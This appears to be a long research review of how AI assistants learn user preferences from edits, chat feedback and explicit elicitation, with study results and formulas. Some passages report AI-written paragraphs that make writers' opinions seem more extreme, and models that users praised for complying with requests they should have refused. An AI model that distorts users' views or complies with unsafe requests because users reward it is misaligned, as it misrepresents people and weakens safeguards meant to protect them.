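One participant in the running-list group was writing for children and got a four-sentence summary about NotebookLM, Google's note-taking tool. The instructions asked for an exciting text with simple words. The participant cut the summary to two sentences, rephrased it a little and kept "AI-driven" as a description of the tool.

GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences from this edit. They included brevity, but also a factual tone, consistent use of the present tense and a "lack of imagery or figurative language". Its prompt included instructions to consider features such as imagery and tense, and to infer preferences from what the user had or had not changed. It therefore took the fact that the participant hadn't added imagery as a preference for having none. Someone making a children's programme probably doesn't have that preference, but GPT-4o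 would have applied it to the next draft.

Even the correct inferences didn't always help. GPT-4o noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries didn't get shorter. The note didn't include the old or new length, so the assistant had no target length. The lists also contained little about why people had removed particular passages.

### Sixteen people who left the first summary alone

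Of the 64 people who completed the study, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes, too little time to read the instructions and all ten summaries. They excluded another 16 for not changing the first summary. They assumed that this summary always needed editing, since the assistant had learned nothing yet, and that anyone who left it unchanged wasn't taking the task seriously.

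Their own results make the assumption doubtful, at least for managers. People rated the drafts about 22.5 points more suitable for managers than for children, so someone in the manager group could reasonably have left the first summary alone. The researchers treated an unedited draft as a reason for exclusion when it came from a real person, but when it came from a user simulated by GPT-4o, they kept it in the data and counted it as a perfect match.

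CIPHER makes the opposite assumption about people, treating little or no editing as confirmation that its description is right.

As a check, Gröner and Chiou put the 16 people back into the analysis. All three groups now appeared to edit less, and the group with the running list was still the only one to improve significantly. The paper reports a p-value of .002 for this improvement, but the test statistic, $t(14)=2.24$, gives about .02 for a one-sided test, so the evidence is weaker than reported. The check also leaves out the 18 fast finishers.

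The check shows that the comparison between methods doesn't depend on these 16 people, but it doesn't explain why they left the first summary unchanged. Their ratings could help to answer that, since someone who rated it 90 probably liked it, while someone who rated it 40 probably didn't want to do the work of editing it. But Gröner and Chiou analysed these ratings only together with everyone else's.

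How much an assistant can conclude from an unedited draft depends on whether the user read it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the assistant's drafts suit the user. A user who reads them leaves 90% of the suitable drafts alone, and 20% of the unsuitable ones. A user who doesn't read them leaves everything alone. The probability that an unedited draft was suitable is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2}\approx 0.82$$

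for the user who reads, but still 50% for the one who doesn't. If the assistant thinks both kinds of user equally likely, it should put the probability at $0.95/(0.95+0.6)$, or 61%.

Edits are still informative however many users never read their drafts. Only users who read their drafts edit them, so the probability that an edited draft was unsuitable stays at $0.8/(0.8+0.1)$, or 89%. This no longer holds if people make token edits to look busy or finish quickly, as some of the participants who only cut sentences may have done.

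### Starting from someone else's draft

A draft influences even a conscientious editor. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues raise this objection and illustrate it with a summary of an article about hot dogs. The assistant had wrongly inferred that the user wanted questions and answers. The simulated user, who actually preferred a style for young children, changed the wording to "yummy snack" and "super popular" but kept the four questions. When it wrote a summary from scratch, it used ordinary paragraphs.

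The assistant's mistake had become part of the user's text. A program that treats unchanged features as preferences would count the remaining questions as evidence that its guess was right and write more drafts in that format.

This is a single example with a language model as the user, whereas Baumler and colleagues' evidence comes from real people. Gröner and Chiou expect people to limit their effort by settling for an acceptable text, which is called satisficing.

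Anchoring and satisficing both leave the final text close to the draft, but they differ in what the user ends up wanting. If our note-taker is satisficing, she keeps a question-and-answer format because changing it is too much work. She still prefers bullets, and an assistant could learn this by offering her a bulleted version. If she is anchored, seeing the questions has changed how she thinks of the article, and she may no longer want bullets for this summary.

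Removing the draft has a drawback too, because the user's text becomes harder to interpret. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had PRELUDE's simulated users write from scratch, the correlation between the accuracy of the inferred description and edit distance weakened from −0.35 to −0.03. Two people who write independently will choose different words even if they want the same style. An edit shows where the user chose to depart from a shared text, although that text also limits how far she departs.

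### Writers who preferred the AI's paragraph

To measure how far a draft pulls people away from what they would have written, researchers need a text those people wrote before seeing the draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected such texts from 1,501 UK adults for *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Participants responded to three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

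One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph, based on only her rating, her list of reasons or her own paragraph. The researchers asked her to edit it "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". Finally, she chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. Most edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited versions, where 1 means identical. Röttger and colleagues had planned to analyse how much people edited, but because edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, they instead analysed whether people edited at all.

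Writers edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs even when the model was given only the rating. In those cases, the model had to supply its own reasons, although the writer had just listed hers. A program that treated the unedited paragraph as her ideal might credit her with arguments she had never thought of.

The anchoring argument predicts the results so far, but in 63.0% of cases, writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. They strictly preferred their own in 15.7% and had no preference in the rest. Both paragraphs were already finished, so choosing their own would have taken no extra effort. In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said they did so because it reflected their opinion better.

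Writers left about 3,470 of the 4,503 paragraphs unchanged, and strictly preferred their own in 708 cases. Even if all 708 were among the unchanged paragraphs, writers would still have liked about 80% of the unchanged ones at least as much as their own. That fits approval better than laziness as the reason they didn't edit, though reading a fluent version may also have changed what some writers thought they meant.

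The writers didn't approve of everything in the text. Separate readers, who weren't told about the AI, rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI's version. Their impressions of the writers were also further from how the writers described themselves. On average, the writers rated their willingness to accept AI making their political views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 80.8 for making their writing clearer.

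In a second study with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers therefore think it unlikely that writers accepted the exaggeration out of ignorance. But a general warning doesn't show a writer which sentence overstates her view, so the writers may still not have noticed the exaggeration.

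A third study supports a different explanation, that writers accept some exaggeration along with qualities they like. The researchers had the AI write several paragraphs and used reward models to pick the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's own. This reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also made the writers seem less confident and less clear.

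An unedited draft, like a choice between two summaries, therefore doesn't show which features the user wanted and which she put up with. An assistant trained on these unedited paragraphs could infer that writers want their opinions exaggerated, although most of them objected to the exaggeration when asked.

Nobody in these studies was going to send the paragraph to an employer or publish it under their own name. Röttger and colleagues expect that people may read more carefully and edit more when the stakes are higher. If they do, an unedited email to a boss would be better evidence of approval than an unedited summary for someone's own notes.

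## Is the feedback in real conversations informative or mostly noise?

People in ordinary chats give feedback because they still need a good answer, whereas study participants give it because researchers ask for it. For example, a user who gets a summary of the wrong document might type "no, I meant the other file." Two public collections hold about a million conversations each. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare language models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations.

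Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from such remarks.

### Finding the feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such remarks into five categories:

- Rephrasing: the user makes the same request again in other words.
- Correction: she points out an error and how to fix it, as in "no, I meant the other file".
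- Complaint without correction: "that's wrong".
- Request for clarification: she asks for something the reply should have included, or asks "are you sure?"
- Praise: "thank you".

One researcher read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Rephrasings (37) and requests for clarification (24) were the most common, and only 9 were praise.

A language model then used the definitions to search the same conversations for feedback. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched what the human reader had found. It missed about four in ten of the human reader's findings, and more than half of the passages it flagged didn't match any of them. Some of these errors are debatable. After asking a chatbot how it worked, one person wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The language model labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered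 it a new question.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Users tried again with feedback in about 36% of messages after the first in each conversation, and gave praise in fewer than 2%, since satisfied users often just leave. The feedback category was broad. For example, one user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how that world's social classes saw the practice. The second message was counted as feedback, but it could equally be a new question.

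### Rewriting the answers people complained about

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that the user complained. They collected requests from conversation logs where the reply had drawn negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, then wrote two new replies to each request, one after seeing only the request and the other after also seeing the old reply and the user's remark.

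A reward model compared the two replies. Given only the original request, it preferred the reply that used the feedback in 19% of comparisons on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When it was also given the user's feedback, these figures rose to 48% and 44%, still less than half.

The researchers then used SFT to train two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce the new replies from the original requests alone. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, whose requests come from real users and are over five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results of training on 20,000 WildChat conversations.

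| Training replies | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, using the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Models trained using the feedback scored highest on MT-Bench but lowest of the trained models on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. With LMSYS conversations, using the feedback raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.68, left Mistral's unchanged, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

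Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed. A model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. The training method makes this likely because it teaches the model to produce a reply that depends on a later remark, which the model won't have when it answers. If a user asks for a pasta recipe, then adds that it should be vegan, SFT teaches the model to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. Guessing what people usually want may help more with short, vague questions than with long requests, which leave less to guess.

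Some of the noise probably came from the program that detected feedback rather than from the users. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with an improved prompt and tested it on 109 conversations that they had labelled by hand. About 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback. In a second test, only 30% of the messages it flagged as negative feedback were correctly classified. The 61% and 30% figures are hard to reconcile, but either means that many of the messages treated as complaints in the training data were something else. If a user had moved on to a new question, rewriting the previous reply to address her message would make it answer a question she hadn't yet asked.

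Praise was also a poor signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and on LMSYS they were of lower quality. The researchers read them and found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Training Vicuna to favour praised replies and avoid criticised ones lowered its WildBench score to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

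In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained one model on about 8,400 praised replies and another on the same number of randomly chosen replies. Compared with the untrained model's answers, GPT-4 preferred the first model's in 78% of cases and the second model's in 75%, so most of the gain came from training on chat replies of any kind.

### Faults with a known answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful, but the models judging the results don't detect its benefit. To show this, they needed cases where everyone could agree on what was wrong.

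They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a language model insert one fault at a time. The fault could be a reversed cause and effect, a missing detail, a wrong name or number, or a reversed condition. In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts lost the condition that limited it to those accounts, so it would delete every user. The same model wrote a short, casual remark on how to fix each fault. A manual check of 64 damaged answers found that 92% were wrong.

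Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each damaged answer with and without the remark. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other didn't, and shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed revision.

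| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted faults, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For the small model on inserted faults, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead, a slightly smaller gain.)

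Feedback helped in every row, and it helped the small model more. Part of the benefit came from being told there was a fault, which the prompt for revising without feedback didn't mention. With only a remark like "wrong" or "nope", the large model gained 3 points and the small one 10, about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

Over all the real cases, the judge preferred the large model's revision without feedback 55% of the time and the one with feedback 32.5% of the time. If the feedback had merely been useless, the judge should have chosen each about equally often.

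The judge could recognise the inserted faults. When it compared an original answer with its damaged version, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of fault. But those two texts differed only in the fault, while two revisions differ in many ways. Revisions made with feedback had more changes to substance, and those made without it had more changes to style, such as tone and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favours polish over correctness.

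They tried to get both by revising the large model's failed answers a second time, now with feedback. The judge liked these better than the first attempts but less than answers revised twice without feedback, by 29% to 57%.

A judge also seems to miss faults it would have missed as a writer. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by the small model in which only one had fixed the fault. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the fault unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. This could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the small model's revisions much more accurately than the large model's, since a fault that Gemini 3 Flash can't fix unaided is likely to be hard for the stronger Gemini model too. With revisions by a third model, gpt-oss-20b, it chose correctly in 95% of cases, so the severity of the bias varies.

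### What counts as fixed

The evidence from inserted faults is strong because the researchers knew the right answer and human annotators mostly agreed with the model that checked the revisions. Kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On real feedback, kappa was only 0.24.

Real conversations have no answer key, so a revision counts as "fixed" if it addressed the user's remark. This rewards taking the remark literally, even when it is wrong. Suppose our note-taker wrongly insists that farming began in Europe. A revision that agrees with her counts as fixed, and a judge that prefers the accurate summary counts as mistaken. The researchers filtered the feedback to remove cases like this, but they may have missed some. And if a user wrote only "you're wrong", her remark isn't enough to tell whether the new answer is right.

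The comparison also favours feedback by design, because only one model saw the remark and was told to respond to it, and the check was whether the revision did so. The increase from 70% to 89% shows that a model can do what a user asks, but not that the answer improved. The 34% in the last column has the same weakness because it depends on those uncertain labels, so some of the judge's apparent errors on real data may be correct decisions.

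The judge compared revisions without the user's remark. It shouldn't need the remark to spot an inserted fault, since deleting every account is wrong no matter who asked, but without it the judge can't tell what the user wanted on a matter of taste. This may also be why the reward model used by Liu and colleagues scored the rewritten replies so much higher once it was given the remark.

Judge bias can't fully explain the earlier training results either. GPT-4 scored both MT-Bench and WildBench with the same instructions, yet using the feedback mostly helped on one and hurt on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they tested only revisions. They also couldn't check the judge's choices against people's, because their annotators found such long, technical answers too hard to compare.

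### The vegan recipe

Before running the test on real feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to filter it, keeping only remarks the model judged would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the remarks, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of its decisions found 86% correct. The good results for real feedback therefore apply to about half of it. Liu and colleagues used negative feedback without this filter, which partly explains why the two groups disagree.

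One of the discarded remarks came from the user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The remark may be the most useful thing she has ever told the assistant about what she wants, but it is noise as training data for everyone, since most people who ask for pasta haven't asked for a vegan dish. The filter's instructions also listed "make it shorter" as an example of what to discard, so the filter would have removed our note-taker's "too long for my notes" as well.

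Pooling remarks from different users can mislead a developer even if every remark is sincere. Suppose 100 people ask for a pasta recipe and all get one with parmesan. Five are vegan and complain, while the other 95 use the recipe without commenting. Every remark about the cheese in the log is negative, although 95% of the people were happy with it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort remarks instead of discarding all the personal ones. They first split a message into separate points. Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be the set of replies that fully satisfy the request $x$, and $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ those that also satisfy a point $c$ from the user's feedback. Each point then belongs to one of three classes:

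- A fix, if $\mathcal{V}(x;c)=\mathcal{V}(x)$. Every good reply already has this property, as with a correct cooking time.
- A refinement, if $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ is smaller than $\mathcal{V}(x)$ but not empty. Good pasta recipes can contain cheese, so "make it vegan" belongs here.
- Nothing to learn, if the point is unclear, contradicts the request or asks for something else.

One method trains one set of additional weights only on fixes, which change the model's default answers, and a second set on refinements. With the second set, the model reads a new request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change.

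This should keep one vegan user's feedback from changing the pasta recipes everyone else gets. But the second set of weights receives only the request and the answer as input, not the user's identity. It could learn that people planning a dinner for a large group often want a vegan option. If the vegan user types the same request for pasta next week, it can't take her diet into account unless the conversation mentions it.

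### Keeping each remark with its author

Jin and colleagues take into account who is giving the feedback. A language model reads all of a user's messages and lists up to five points about how she likes the assistant to respond. This list is similar to the preference descriptions that CIPHER infers from edits. When the user complains about a reply, the model uses her complaint to rewrite it. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the description of her preferences in the prompt. If that description mentions that she is vegan, the model can learn to give vegan recipes to users described as vegan rather than to anyone who asks about pasta.

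Many requests get no follow-up. For these, a second version of the method samples 64 replies. A reward model, given the description, then picks the best and worst replies as a training pair.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. A stronger model compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking into account the user's earlier conversations. With a description in the prompt, the untrained model won 31.3% of comparisons. Training on rewrites guided by user feedback raised this to 54.9%, while training on replies the model had rewritten from scratch, without seeing the feedback, raised it to 47.3%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the feedback.

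The feedback made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark with no information about users. The model scored 35.2 after training on rewrites guided by feedback and 34.7 after training on rewrites from scratch. One would expect this if the feedback mostly reveals what particular people like. Ten human judges preferred the model trained with feedback to the model without this training in 72.6% of comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the version trained on rewrites from scratch.

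The same study provides some of the best evidence that the feedback is noisy. Training on all the rewrites improved results by only 2.5 points on the test with users and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. The gains rose to 23.4 and 17.7 points when the researchers first removed requests that looked poor and rewrites that a reward model scored below the original reply.

They may have added some of this noise themselves. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they replaced its replies in the logs with Llama's but kept the users' messages. One user had complained, "i said 2000 + word", about a ChatGPT essay. After the replacement, that complaint would follow a different essay, which might already have been long enough.

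If reward models share the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in their judge, filtering feedback with a reward model will discard some real corrections, especially of mistakes that a model would not detect without the user's help.

### Learning from whatever the user types next

All these methods have to decide which messages are feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip this step. Their method gives the model the user's next message and measures how its opinion of its own reply changes. For a request $x$, a reply made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ and a next message $o$, the signal for token $i$ is

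$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only yes or no. Given this objection, the model assigns much lower probability to the words after "YES", so training discourages them. If she had replied by asking for the product of 27 and 4, the probabilities would have barely changed. The same pattern appeared in the 24 conversations examined, where unrelated follow-ups produced almost no signal.

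They trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. They then repeated the training for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 random conversations. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores.

| Training conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
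| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations. They include a gain on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows instructions, so a judge's preference for polished answers can't explain all of them. With random conversations, the gains shrink and two scores fall slightly. Raw chat logs therefore seem to contain a weak general signal that selection strengthens. The signal's strength also depends on how well the model understands users' follow-ups. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts.

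The method still has the parmesan problem, because the five vegans' complaints make cheese less likely in the next pasta recipe, while the 95 people who left without replying provide no next message to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

Training a separate copy of the model for each person would keep the vegans' complaints from affecting everyone else's responses. The researchers tested this with simulated users. For a user who liked concise, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 exchanges, the model adapted. However, the same language model wrote this user's messages and judged the results, and the simulated user always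 replied.

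## Does it help to show users what was inferred and let them correct it?

Most of the methods described so far act on an interpretation of feedback that the user never sees. If our note-taker turns a summary into bullets, an assistant could tell her "You like bullet points in summaries" before it applies this preference to another draft. She could confirm the statement, delete it, or change it to "only when I'm taking notes". CIPHER's descriptions are short enough to show to users, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments users corrected only the drafts.

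A user's correction could settle questions that many more edits would leave open, such as whether she cared about layout or length. But correcting a guess would take her time, and she might agree with one just because it sounds plausible. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the idea on 899 people.

### Naming the reasons for a choice

Their method starts from choices between two options, which leave open which of the many differences mattered. It therefore has a language model work out in advance what people might care about in a domain such as films:

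1. The model reads 100 pairs of options and lists five reasons why someone might pick each one.
2. It groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 to 15 named dimensions. One of the dimensions for films is "emotional depth", with *Meet the Spartans* as an example of the low end and *The Color Purple* of the high end.
3. For each dimension, the model judges which of two options has more of the quality. A Bradley–Terry fit turns many such judgements into a score for each option.
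4. A linear fit finds the direction in the text encoder's 4,096-number space that best predicts the scores.

After each choice, the system selects the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and shows the user a statement about each. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* might read "You love emotional depth". Statements about films use five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love", and the system sets the level by how far apart the two films are. In one version of the interface, users could only affirm or remove each statement. In another, they could pick any of the five levels, with the system's guess already selected.

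### From corrections to weights

The fitted model gives each dimension a weight, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. For choice $t$, let $u_t$ list the differences between the two options on these dimensions, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the user picked the first option and 0 if she picked the second. The best weights minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^\top\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

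- The sum over choices is the Bradley–Terry fit. It is small when the weights make the user's actual choices probable.
- The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, so that a few choices can't produce extreme ones.
- The term with $\mu$ penalises distance from $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the user's responses to the statements. For each dimension, the system averages the levels she affirmed or picked, counting a removed statement as zero. It then rescales $\bar\theta$ to the same overall size as the weights fitted from choices alone.

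In the first section, the note-taker preferred a summary that was one unit ahead on each of brevity, bullets and plain wording. With $\lambda=0.5$ and no feedback, each of the three gets a weight of 0.43. If she then affirms the statement about brevity and removes the other two, brevity gets 0.62 and the others get 0.25 each with $\mu=0.5$. With $\mu=5$, brevity gets 0.73 and the others get 0.05 each. The differences between the weights come entirely from her correction, because her choice raises all three equally.

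### Twenty choices about dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices. In each experiment, about a third of participants saw no statements, a third could affirm or remove them, and a third could change the level. For each choice, the researchers then fitted a model to the person's other choices and tested how well it predicted that one.

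For participants who saw no statements, they compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the encoder's space. For everyone else, they compared models that used the named dimensions with and without the participant's feedback. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points. The "tuned" columns use values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ chosen on other participants, and the "live" columns use the values in place during the experiments.

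| Change to the model | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding statements affirmed or removed | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding levels picked by the user | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

For real participants, the paper shows the underlying accuracies only as curves on graphs, but it gives exact figures for simulations of the same procedure. In the simulations, where guessing would get 50% of choices right, the models got 52% to 57% right with random directions, 56% to 65% with named dimensions, and 62% to 64% with both named dimensions and feedback.

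Because random directions are easy to beat, Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named dimensions with the ten directions along which the options vary most, a standard statistical summary. The named dimensions gave better predictions for dilemmas and about equally good ones for films. So a developer can use human-readable dimensions without losing accuracy.

The feedback helped less reliably. Affirming and removing statements about films did not help, and with the live settings only the 1.8-point gain on dilemmas was statistically significant. Feedback helped most after the first few choices and less as the model received more. Each person had to respond to 60 statements over 20 choices, which is a lot of work for a gain of a few points.

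Some of the gain may come from the system's guesses rather than from users' corrections. The comparison model used no feedback, but even a participant who affirmed every statement supplied a full set of weights, all guessed by the system. A stricter test would compare the guesses users had corrected with the same guesses left unreviewed.

Participants nevertheless preferred the models that used their feedback. They compared two profiles of their own preferences on a six-point scale, scored so that positive numbers favoured the profile with feedback. The average scores were 0.47 and 0.64 for dilemmas and 1.07 and 1.37 for films. Participants also rated the predictions of the model with feedback as more accurate. But these models used the live settings, and feedback had hardly improved their accuracy on films. Participants may have liked the profiles with feedback because they recognised their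 own answers in them.

### From films to drafts

Neither experiment involved edits to a draft. Wojtowicz and colleagues produced 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but didn't test them on anyone's choices. The dimensions captured about 6% of the variance between responses, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

The dimensions explain 6% of the variance in the encoder's numbers, so users couldn't confirm or correct most of the ways in which two answers differ. The dimensions could still explain more than 6% of what users prefer. Some of them also overlap, such as "conciseness" and "efficiency", which are both about saving the reader time.

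Edits might suit the method better than choices do, since the user herself makes every change between draft and revision. However, the interface lets her change only the strength of a preference. If our note-taker wants bullets in her notes but nowhere else, she can't express that with any of the five levels.

### Asking an open question

A system can also ask users what they want without guessing first. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe an early method of this kind, GATE (generative active task elicitation), first released in 2023. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes, then predicted which articles they would like, when they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they would consider valid. Other participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled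 examples.

The study had 388 participants, and its main score rewarded methods for learning quickly as well as accurately. Open-ended questions beat the alternatives for articles and email addresses and matched written paragraphs for the moral judgements. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. A later version, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), trained a model to ask questions that made a good answer more likely. Its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, but it was tested only with simulated users.

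GATE keeps the raw conversation and rereads it for each decision. CLIPR, the system introduced in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), turns the answers into a short list of rules that the user can read, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then checks how well the rules work and may question the user again if accuracy falls too far, by default more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average so far. If accuracy had averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, CLIPR would consider asking again once it fell below 68%.

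Before CLIPR adopts a revised rule, it tests the new list on the decisions made since the last update and rejects it if accuracy would drop, which protects the user from a confused answer. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the test rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. But it would also tend to reject a correct change if the user had changed her mind, because the new rule would fit her old decisions worse. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume preferences stay stable.

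Thirty people aged 18 to 30 compared CLIPR with GATE and CIPHER as kitchen assistants. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five questions at the start. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the preferred option.

| Type of request | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples used for learning | 84.0 | 69.5 | 61.4 |
| New objects, situations or constraints | 87.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 |

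On the new types of request, only CLIPR's lead over CIPHER was statistically significant. Participants also found CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating than the other two, and 96.7% agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Every request came with a labelled correct option, and the researchers used the same preference profile for all three methods. The scores may therefore show how well each method recovered an assigned set of preferences rather than the participant's own. The task is also a poor fit for CIPHER, because replacing one listed action with another gives much less evidence of what a user prefers than rewriting a paragraph does.

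CLIPR also saves the user less effort than it appears to. She answers fewer questions, but she has to keep supervising, because CLIPR can detect a drop in accuracy only if she accepts or rejects every decision and, after a rejection, names the option she wanted.

### When people want to be asked

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want an assistant to ask about their preferences at all. In one example, a user says she likes savoury food, later talks about trying nearby bakeries, and finally mentions that she now enjoys sweet things. Her preference is first established, then uncertain, then revised. Annotators in five languages read 500 dialogues like this, with three people per dialogue, and picked the reply they preferred. The table gives the percentages.

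| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Adjusts to the new evidence | 1.2 | 9.5 | 26.2 |

When the user's preference was uncertain, annotators liked a stated guess and an open question about equally, at 28.4% and 27.0%. When the preference was established, fewer than 5% wanted either. An assistant that asked for confirmation after every choice, as in the film experiment, would probably irritate people in daily use. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they never had to answer the questions.

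Eight language models mostly acted on the old preference anyway. Other models judged the eight models' approach acceptable in 83.1% of established cases, but in only 36.9% of uncertain cases and 47.9% of revised ones. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62% on uncertain cases and 68% on revised ones.

The models could recognise a good reply. Given four candidates, two of them acceptable, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time in all three situations. When Dey and colleagues specified the approach, the models followed it in 95% of cases. But they had trouble deciding to ask without being told to. None of the prompts the researchers tried fixed this consistently, though training on people's choices helped.

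### What people correct

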